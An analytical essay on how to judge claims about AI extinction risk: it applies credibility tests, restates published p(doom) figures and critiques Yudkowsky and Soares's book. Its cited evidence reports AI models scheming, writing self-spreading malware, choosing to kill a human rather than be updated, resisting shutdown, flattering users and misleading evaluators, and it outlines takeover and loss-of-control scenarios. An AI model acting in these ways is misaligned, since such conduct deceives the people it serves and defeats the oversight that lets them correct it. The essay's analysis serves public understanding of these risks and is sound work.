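# How to judge the credibility of statements about AI risk, from near-certain doom to government reports

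## The five kinds of statement and the four tests

The AI risk movement is a loose set of people and organisations that treat catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence as a serious possibility and work to prevent it. The worry is nearly as old as computing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Most of the public has encountered it only recently, through wildly different estimates of the chance of doom, known as p(doom). Scribner collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people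 who give a p(doom) mean extinction, while others would also count the collapse of civilisation.

Few readers can settle the matter by working through the technical arguments. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and doesn't trust her own opinions in the field enough to choose between them. She can still look at how each expert argues, what each stands to gain and their track records. The four tests below, of mechanism, hedging, updating and betting, apply that idea to statements about AI.

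### Why some people expect a catastrophe

The argument begins with superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call to prohibit its development for now.

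Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and they cannot fully predict the behaviour that results. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned something that matched the intended goal only while the coin stayed put.

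Anyone watching that agent can see its mistake, but the fear concerns systems whose work people can no longer check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that developers have so far relied on human evaluators to spot and penalise signs of misalignment. That method is limited by the evaluators' judgement. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

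A misaligned system need not hate anybody to be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, without interference and without being switched off, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to seek those things whatever it is ultimately after. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, build their review around this idea. Its feared result is loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people cannot readily regain it. The worst version is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future, could happen without a single death. (There are other routes to disaster. People might use powerful AI to make weapons, or hand over so many decisions that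 nobody is in charge any more.)

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system can break free of control in this way only if it has the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the access it needs. Sceptics doubt one or another of these conditions. The arguments that *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts include the claims that people can oversee AI systems and unplug them, and that rival AIs would keep one another in check. The evidence so far is consistent with both views. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), today's systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, but this is evidence about the components of a loss of control, not that current systems could cause a full one.

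### Who makes the statements

Near-certain pessimists put the chance of extinction, given some condition, at roughly 95% or more. Yampolskiy is one, as are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They write to stop people from building it. Only their readers and donors have the power to make them correct a figure.

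Moderates take the risk seriously but give it a probability well short of certainty, though some of their estimates are alarming. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two from 2026: Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives about 20% to AI misalignment ending normal life within a year. Moderates mostly want precautions, such as more research or a treaty to slow development. Part of their case is simple arithmetic. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves, in expectation, over eight million lives, though he says he is far too uncertain to defend any particular position. Moderates answer to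 their colleagues and often to an employer, which in Hubinger's case is a company building the technology.

AI companies publish risk reports, which assess the danger their own models pose, and safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. These documents are meant to show regulators, customers and staff that the company is controlling the danger. A company is accountable first to its investors, but increasingly to the law as well. A California act of September 2025 requires large developers to publish frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, and imposes civil penalties for violations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

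Critics are particularly suspicious of company warnings. When a firm spends hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology and also calls it potentially catastrophic, they hear hypocrisy or fear-based marketing, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes. The same column notes that the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. So the people best placed to judge the technology also have the most to gain. Medicine has a similar problem. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors, a gap that could arise without anyone lying.

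Governments commission reports to give policymakers a common account of the evidence. The main one, the *International AI Safety Report*, makes no policy recommendations. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations review it, so its wording will tend to be what they can all accept.

Academic surveys measure what a group of researchers believes, and the people who run them are accountable to peer reviewers and to anyone who repeats the work. Scribner charts a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That figure is evidence about AI only to the extent that the experts are in a position to know.

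### What the tests measure

Some critics liken warnings about AI to religious prophecy. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, describes a "millenarian death cult" in the San Francisco Bay Area that has added charts and simulations to a very old message. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, argue that the AI industry's leading voices re-enact the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, both in their promises of salvation and in their warnings. The likeness may well be real, but it cannot settle whether the danger exists. An engineer who has found a crack in a dam also warns of destruction and urges people to act, so readers need to judge such warnings by something other than their tone.

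The tests measure credibility, meaning how far a source deserves trust before one has checked its argument. They don't establish whether a claim is true, and a careful forecaster who is wrong can do better on them than a crank who is right. Goldman distinguishes two ways a listener might justify accepting a conclusion. She might see that the premises are true and support it. Or, if she can't see that, she might infer from the way an expert argues that this expert probably knows more than the rival does. The tests are for the listener in the second position. Once she can check the argument itself, it should count for more than any of the tests.

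Counting heads is a tempting alternative, but it works only when the heads are somewhat independent. Suppose X believes a claim H, and it then emerges that Y believes it too. On Goldman's Bayesian analysis, Y's agreement should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If someone would repeat another person's claim just as readily when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence, even if a thousand people do the same. More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. This is good evidence that the concern has spread but much weaker evidence that it is correct, since many signatories may have learned it from the same few writers.

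### The four tests

**Mechanism.** *Does the statement give a causal path whose steps someone could check?* A protest poster reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL", which Wennerberg credits to the group Stop AI, gives no path. Uuk and colleagues break loss of control into eight properties a dangerous system might have, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself, and grade the studies on each. A reader can then see that several independent experiments have found deception, while the two studies of self-copying have conflicting results.

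Detail alone is not enough for a scenario to pass. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has an AI seed major cities with silent biological weapons and trigger them with a chemical spray. This is vivid, but nobody can check it in advance. The steps worth looking for are earlier ones that require something observable to happen first. It also helps to ask which steps are unsettled. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives.

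Reassuring statements have to pass the same test. "We can always unplug it" assumes that someone would notice the trouble while they could still unplug the system. Gowers thinks of the debate as layers, with the objections people think of first at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and replies to those replies higher up. A source on either side does badly if it repeats a bottom-layer argument without showing awareness of the standard reply.

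**Hedging.** *Does the stated confidence fit the evidence?* A hedge is wording or a number that limits the strength of a claim, and a good one shows what is uncertain and why. After reviewing 19 studies, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible". They explain that the phrase grades the evidence rather than giving a probability, so it does not mean the risk is unlikely. They also note that the systems studied are already a generation old and that their selection of studies probably favours striking positive results. The two lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which handles enquiries about the call to prohibit superintelligence. One might not expect such restraint from them, so it deserves some extra credit.

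A source can fail this test by being too certain or too vague. A figure of 99.99% leaves one chance in ten thousand for all possible mistakes in the reasoning combined, which is hard to justify for an argument about machines nobody has built. A report in which everything "could" happen, with no likelihoods given, also fails because no outcome would count against it. Hinton does better than both. He gave a figure of 10% to 20% and said that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried a terrifying claim under dry qualifiers, which may be a fair criticism of the style but is separate from credibility. The claim had a number, a deadline and a description of what would count, which is more than most warnings offer.

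**Updating.** *Has the source changed its view when evidence came in, and said so?* The best evidence of this is a dated revision that gives the old view, the new one and the reason for the change. Bengio and colleagues include passages on what has changed since the previous edition. Gowers recalls arguing against extinction risk in a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, and now concedes that he had little to offer beyond bottom-layer arguments. A source that has not changed its view may still pass, since there may have been no reason to change it, but it should be able to name something that would. Forecasters do badly on this test when, as Recht complains, they invite the public to count their hits and overlook their misses.

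**Betting.** *Has the source bet money or made a scored forecast on anything observable?* Goldman pointed out that an ordinary person in 2000 could not tell whether an astronomer was right about an eclipse in 2130, but anyone outside on the day will be able to. Even a novice who knows no astronomy can see that someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. The Brier score, where lower is better, measures a forecaster's record precisely. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecaster who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not.

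On this test, a strong source has made dated predictions that a neutral party could judge. Wennerberg reports one such prediction from the AI Futures Project, that on the current path an AI able to match the employees of an AI lab will arrive sometime in 2027. A weak source has forecast only the end of the world, and no one could collect on a bet about that. Recht objects even to dated predictions like those in *AI 2027*, arguing that they draw on what engineers and executives already plan to build and so are "design documents, not forecasts". Plans often fail, so a correct prediction is still some evidence of the forecaster's judgment, but mainly about what AI will be able to do. The claim that such AI would lead to catastrophe needs separate support.

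Human extinction has never happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. A speaker can also imitate every mark of credibility and sound better informed than someone honest.

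## First step: restate each claim so that it can be compared

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by the time *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) described the reaction.

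A week later, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), from a newsletter critical of such numbers, quoted Hubinger's reply accurately but a few lines later called it a "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. The article combined Hubinger's probability with roughly Coxon's date, which produced a claim neither man had made.

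Six years make a large difference. If the chance were exactly 10% over ten years, spread evenly, it would be about 1% a year, or roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure for 2030 is probably even lower, because he rates the risk from existing models as low and worries about what later ones might become.

### The five parts of a claim

The remedy is to break a statement into five parts before judging it: the outcome, the condition, the deadline, the probability and the capacity in which the speaker made it. Any part the speaker left out should stay blank. The 2030 date came from filling such a gap with what the speaker probably meant.

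Hubinger's claim comes out fairly complete. The outcome is the death of all humans and the deadline is September 2036. He stated no condition, so the natural reading is that he had already allowed for the chance that nobody builds anything dangerous, or that safeguards work. His probability is only a floor: someone who believed 11% could have written the same post, and so could someone who believed 60%. (The restatement also shows what is missing. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces a BBC report which notes that he did not spell out how AI would wipe people out, so the post does badly on mechanism.)

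The capacity in which Hubinger spoke takes more care to record, because he changed it between sentences. He first wrote that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, which reports his colleagues' view, and then that "I personally" put the chance above 10%. He attributed only "could" to his colleagues, a word that is compatible with a chance of one in a million.

Coxon is also reporting what other AI developers think, and he is a fairly good witness. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, accepts this testimony. But in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he doubts that people at these companies know much about how the world works outside their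 technical field. This distinction seems right. Coxon's post is strong evidence that people in the labs are afraid, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone.

### Some published figures, restated

The outcome has to be written down separately because an estimate of AI risk may not refer to extinction, and two of Geoffrey Hinton's don't. His well-known 10% to 20% often appears in lists of p(doom), but in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* he gave it as the chance that "these things will take over". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* covers another occasion, when he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years.

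Surveys vary in the same way. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. According to Shendruk, specialists in existential risk gave the highest group median for extinction caused by AI by 2100, at 4.75%. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

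| Who | Outcome | Condition | Deadline | Probability | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | All humans killed | None stated | September 2036 | Over 10% | Personal view |
| Hinton, in Fortune | AI systems take over | None stated | None stated | 10% to 20% | Personal view, a "wild guess" |
| Hinton, in Digital Watch | Catastrophic harm to humanity | None stated | 20 years | 20% | Personal view, a "gut feeling" |
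| Amodei, in Scribner | A "catastrophic outcome" | None stated | None stated | 10% to 25% | His own estimate, though he runs Anthropic |
| Yampolskiy, in Scribner | "Doom", not defined | None stated | None stated | 99.99% | Personal view |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence by anything like present methods | None stated | Near-certain | Authors of a book |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | None stated | 2100 | 4.75% | Median of a group |
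| People working on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | None stated | 2100 | 25% | Median of a group |

The probabilities in the last two rows come from different questions, answered by different people. The 2026 question added disempowerment and did not restrict the cause to AI. Specialists may have become more worried in the little over three years between the two, but the fivefold increase in probability does not show by how much. One respondent in 2026 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around. Some forecasting questions use another threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, which would be the worst disaster in history but would leave more than seven billion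 people alive.

Some comparisons are still possible, because some outcomes include others. Extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability of the two. Likewise, anything that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2100. A probability for a narrow outcome by an early date is therefore a minimum for a broader outcome or a later date, but not the reverse. Hubinger's claim implies a probability above 10% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, which can fairly be compared with the specialists' 2022 median and is more than twice as high. Comparing his figure with the 25% from 2026 would be unfair, because his 10% is a minimum for a narrower event and might be consistent with almost any answer to the broader question.

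### From "if anyone builds it" to an overall chance

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim, and its title leaves open whether anyone will build it. To get an overall chance of extinction by this route, one multiplies:

P(everyone dies) = P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies, given that someone builds it)

"Builds it" has to mean building superintelligence under present conditions, with anything like present methods, because that is the claim Yudkowsky and Soares defend. The title contains no number, so we use 99% for the second term, and 95% for comparison.

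| Chance that someone builds it | Overall chance if death is 99% likely | Overall chance if death is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 20% | 19% |

Choosing 95% or 99% hardly changes the overall estimate, which varies almost entirely with the chance that the AI is built. That chance depends on politics, money and engineering as much as on the book's argument about alignment. A reader who accepts the whole argument but thinks governments will probably step in could end up at 20%.

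That is the top of Hinton's range for an AI takeover. Someone else could reach the same number for extinction by being sure that companies will build superintelligence and giving it a one in five chance of killing everyone. The overall figures match, but the first person should want a ban above all, while the second might reasonably put more effort into making the technology safer. An overall p(doom) hides this disagreement, so it is worth also asking for the probability of extinction if superintelligence is built.

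The products in the table cover only the path the book describes. If developers built superintelligence using much better methods, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would not apply, and a reader would have to estimate the danger on that path separately and add it to the product. The products also have no deadline unless the chance of building superintelligence has one. "A 50% chance that someone builds it" might mean by 2035 or ever, and the product covers the same period.

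The calculation also works in reverse, from an overall probability to a conditional one. If someone puts the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade at 10%, puts the chance of superintelligence arriving in that time at 50%, and thinks AI could kill everyone only if it were superintelligent, then their probability of extinction if superintelligence arrives within the decade is 10% ÷ 50%, or 20%. Hubinger's post does not include the number needed to do this for him.

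### From takeover to extinction

Buck Shlegeris has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. That sounds much worse than Hubinger's 10%, but a takeover need not kill everybody. Shlegeris says he mostly agrees with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a fellow safety researcher, that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Together these give

35% × 25% = 8.75%, or roughly 9%.

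So the more alarming headline number turns into an extinction figure slightly below Hubinger's minimum.

Even in this comparison, the 9% is less exact than it looks, because it combines two deadlines. Shlegeris's ten years apply to the takeover. Greenblatt's 25% covers extinction caused by the takeover within about 300 years afterward, excluding cases in which people knowingly choose to die out or to change themselves into something very unlike humans. The chance that a takeover both happens and kills everyone within the ten years must be lower than 9%, unless all the killing is quick. "Mostly agrees" is also imprecise, so a second decimal place would be false precision.

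Greenblatt also estimates that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people now alive. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% gives an expected loss of 17.5% of the world's population, or about 1.4 billion people. Much of that loss would come in futures where humanity survives, so a probability of extinction leaves it out. Shlegeris's 20% is for a different outcome, misalignment ending normal life within a year. A journalist could therefore truthfully report his p(doom) as 9%, 20% or 35%.

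### Common mistakes in retelling

Treating different outcomes as the same is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the "doom" in p(doom) can mean more than one thing. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Amodei's 10% to 25% under that definition. Scribner reports the same range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". If Amodei meant anything as broad as the collapse of civilisation, his estimate for extinction could be 25% at most and might be far lower.

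People drop conditions when they report that Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will die. They are campaigning to stop the thing they think would kill everyone, so they presumably believe it can be stopped. Journalists also add conditions. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) opens by attaching "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's figure, and its headline drops his "more than". The added phrase makes the estimate more comfortable because it suggests that the 10% applies if people are careless, whereas Hubinger's wording covers whatever safeguards people actually end up with. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

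Writers most easily attribute a deadline to the wrong person when two people speak on the same day. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gives Hubinger's date to Coxon, the reverse of the newsletter's mistake. In his headline, Marcus gives the right date for Coxon but rejects a stronger claim than Coxon made. Saying that AI is *not going to* kill all humans by 2030 doesn't answer someone who thinks it could, and a person who puts extinction at 10% by 2036 also expects humanity to be alive in 2030. Marcus has better objections than the one in his title.

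The last mistake is to treat an employee's opinion as the employer's. McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, had the page title "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". That wording suggests that the company had been withholding a finding, but Hubinger was giving his own estimate on social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Hubinger a "serving executive", though the article later notes that the estimate is personal. Even the summary line of Scribner's careful guide refers to "Anthropic's warning".

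Hall notes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic had issued no such warning in those posts and did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment. The closest thing to a company position came a few days later, when Amodei told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he "agrees more than he disagrees" with Coxon, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026). Cooper also asked him whether he believed AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) complains that Amodei changed the subject, and that the closest he came to an answer was to call the "chance that things go wrong" "not all that high". Soares is hostile to Anthropic, but the words he quotes can still be restated. The outcome is that things go wrong, and there is no condition, deadline or number. Some people would describe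 10% as not all that high, so this answer doesn't show whether Amodei disagrees with Hubinger.

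## Reading a claim that extinction is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much plainer than Amodei. They write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) quotes and disputes this thesis in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

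Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of the book, that he wanted to build a superintelligence at the time. Soares is now MIRI's president. Yudkowsky set out his reasons for despair in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points that he called poorly organised. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The 2025 book makes much the same case to the general public, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections in a long online supplement.

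### The argument in five steps

Engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. To make a large language model, they arrange billions of numbers in repetitive structures, then run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The procedure runs for months, over trillions of words. No programmer can read the resulting numbers as if they were code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

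This process yields aims that nobody chose. The authors say a system has an aim if it acts as if it wants something, as a chess program does when it guards its queen and lays traps to win. Companies train AI systems to succeed at ever harder tasks, which the authors think amounts to training them to want things. But different aims can produce the same behaviour in familiar conditions. Their favourite example is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans did not come to want exactly that, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. Yudkowsky gives this case a lot of weight because it is the only one in which such a process has produced general intelligence.

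*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the supplement, adds evidence from real models. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a human rather than be updated. Chatbots have also fed users' delusions, even though they will explain, if asked, that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness is without acting on it.

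The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that orders proteins by email, persuades someone to mix them, and so makes microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. The book has a longer story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. *Resources for Part II* stresses that the story "isn't a prediction". The general claim is that something that thinks thousands of times faster than people, and copies itself in minutes, would find a way to win, as a modern army would against a cavalry regiment from 1825.

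People would then die as a side effect of whatever the AI was doing. Kelsey Piper, who accepts much of this step, suggests in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the AI might use up the oxygen, give off too much waste heat, or want to make sure that nobody builds a rival. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a more hopeful case, in which an AI picks up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it. That would still be plenty for eight billion people. But they reply that there are too many ways to satisfy such a preference. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for everybody's death, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them.

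Finally, Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second try. With unlimited retries, he thinks people would work out the answer within a hundred years. Engineers normally learn from their mistakes. An AI too weak to kill its makers is safe to test, but its successor might not be, and the methods that worked on the weak one would have to work on the strong one the first time. Some problems may not show up earlier at all, since an AI has no real option of overthrowing its makers until it is strong enough to succeed.

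He and Soares don't expect a warning to save anyone either. In *Will there be warning shots?* they predict that each escape attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last, and so won't make the news until one succeeds. They also argue that a warning doesn't help people who don't know what to do about it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* they give the example of OceanGate, whose tourist submersible imploded on a dive to the *Titanic*.

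### Why they are so sure

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence rests on a distinction they label "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" in *Resources for Introduction*. They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people, but easy to predict that it would kill them. MIRI's short statement of the case, *The Problem*, follows the same pattern. Its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. But they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if it comes this decade.

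A person can be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. An amateur who plays the best chess program, for example, can't predict which moves will beat him, but he can be sure of losing, because a vast number of different games end that way. Yudkowsky's argument is similar. He thinks several points on his list are fatal on their own, so a critic who answers one still has to answer the others. He argues that training may not instil the aim that the engineers rewarded. If it does, the human raters will have rewarded the wrong thing, because they make systematic mistakes. An AI that accepts correction would avoid both problems, but an AI that plans well has a reason to resist being switched off. And if one company stops developing AI, another will continue.

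The chess forecast is easy, though, because people have watched chess programs win many games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humans, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to base the same confidence on theory.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making it less than nearly certain that everyone dies, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. If he is right, the danger is either close to 100% or fairly small, and a figure like Hinton's 10% to 20% could only express doubt about which. Yudkowsky asserts this without much argument, and it rules out most of the intermediate positions that moderates hold.

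His hedges are about other things. He says that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He also guarantees that some of his analysis is mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". But an estimate of 99% can be too low by at most one percentage point, so if he doesn't know whether his mistakes make him too pessimistic or too optimistic, admitting them should lower it.

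The case does well on mechanism. It has definite steps and a stated condition, so reviewers have been able to say exactly where they disagree. Its weakness is its heavy use of analogies and parables. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reports that the chapter arguing for misalignment spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary company. An analogy can explain why something might happen, but it can't show how likely it is, because somebody has to choose the analogy. For example, when Yudkowsky and Soares list the ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, Kraus points out that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

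### Would there really be only one try?

According to Piper, the book defends three of its premises at length and barely defends two others. One of those two is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. She thinks many people picture something more like a much better ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer but would have no plans of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that companies are deliberately building agents that act independently. Piper grants the point about the companies, but it shows only that someone will probably try to build the dangerous kind of superintelligence, not that no other kind can be built soon.

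The other neglected premise is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Piper calls this the weakest part of the argument, though waiting would be mad if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Collier makes the same complaint more forcefully. The book's main story depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, but she counts only two sentences on the concept in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. That is an awkward gap in a book written, in its authors' words, "to cover the entire core argument". Progress has also been more gradual than Yudkowsky once expected. AI has spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range he predicted it would cross in almost no time.

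Yudkowsky replied to an early version of Collier's review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. The supplement defends this with an analogy that Barnett and colleagues quote: if you tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew up, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". He has a point, because slow progress helps only if people use the time well, and years of training might mostly teach AI systems to look friendly. But the analogy assumes that people would learn nothing useful about the dragons while they were small.

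Barnett and colleagues think people are already learning. They argue that OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found problems and patched them. They also doubt that a sharp line separates safe systems from dangerous ones. Microsoft is hard to switch off but can't wipe out humanity, and AI systems may spend a long time in a similar position. Kraus adds that people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Their second point is a serious worry, but saying that humans *can't* tell is a much stronger claim than saying that they often fail to.

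The world will also change in the meantime. Kraus points out that Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story begins, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government has any meaningful AI regulation. California passed its law on catastrophic risk while the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved. This doesn't refute the authors, who never offered the story as a prediction, but it is modest evidence that some governments will act before an AI like Sable exists.

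### Would its aims be alien, and would it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares say their real-world cases show "alien drives", but to Barnett and colleagues the behaviour looks human. Blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism all have a long human history, and the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" was imitating a real person. Collier adds that a chatbot's flattery is easy to explain, because it keeps customers coming back. Developers begin by training language models on a vast amount of human writing, and *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that this plausibly gives the models quite human-like representations of concepts such as honesty and helpfulness.

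Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, so they think it is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution. A child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

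The supplement answers that a model playing a sea captain doesn't become one, and a model playing a friendly assistant may not be friendly underneath. Some versions of Claude resist attempts to make them harmful, but *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* argues that many brittle stand-ins for harmlessness would produce the same resistance. It is right that this behaviour doesn't settle what the model would do with far more power. Being human doesn't guarantee being safe either, as the example of Hitler shows. Still, this objection weakens the certainty of extinction more than the idea that AI is dangerous, because a tyrant with recognisably human tastes would probably want some people around.

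The critics disagree about whether a misaligned AI would win. Piper compares plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting to raid the biscuit tin, and thinks a superintelligence with long-term goals could beat humanity fairly easily. Kraus is less sure, because people could strengthen every obstacle that Sable gets past in the story. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could check their orders, and cheap AI systems could read everything a powerful one writes. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humans out. That could happen, but only if all twenty are misaligned, so the argument doesn't independently support the claim that alignment will fail.

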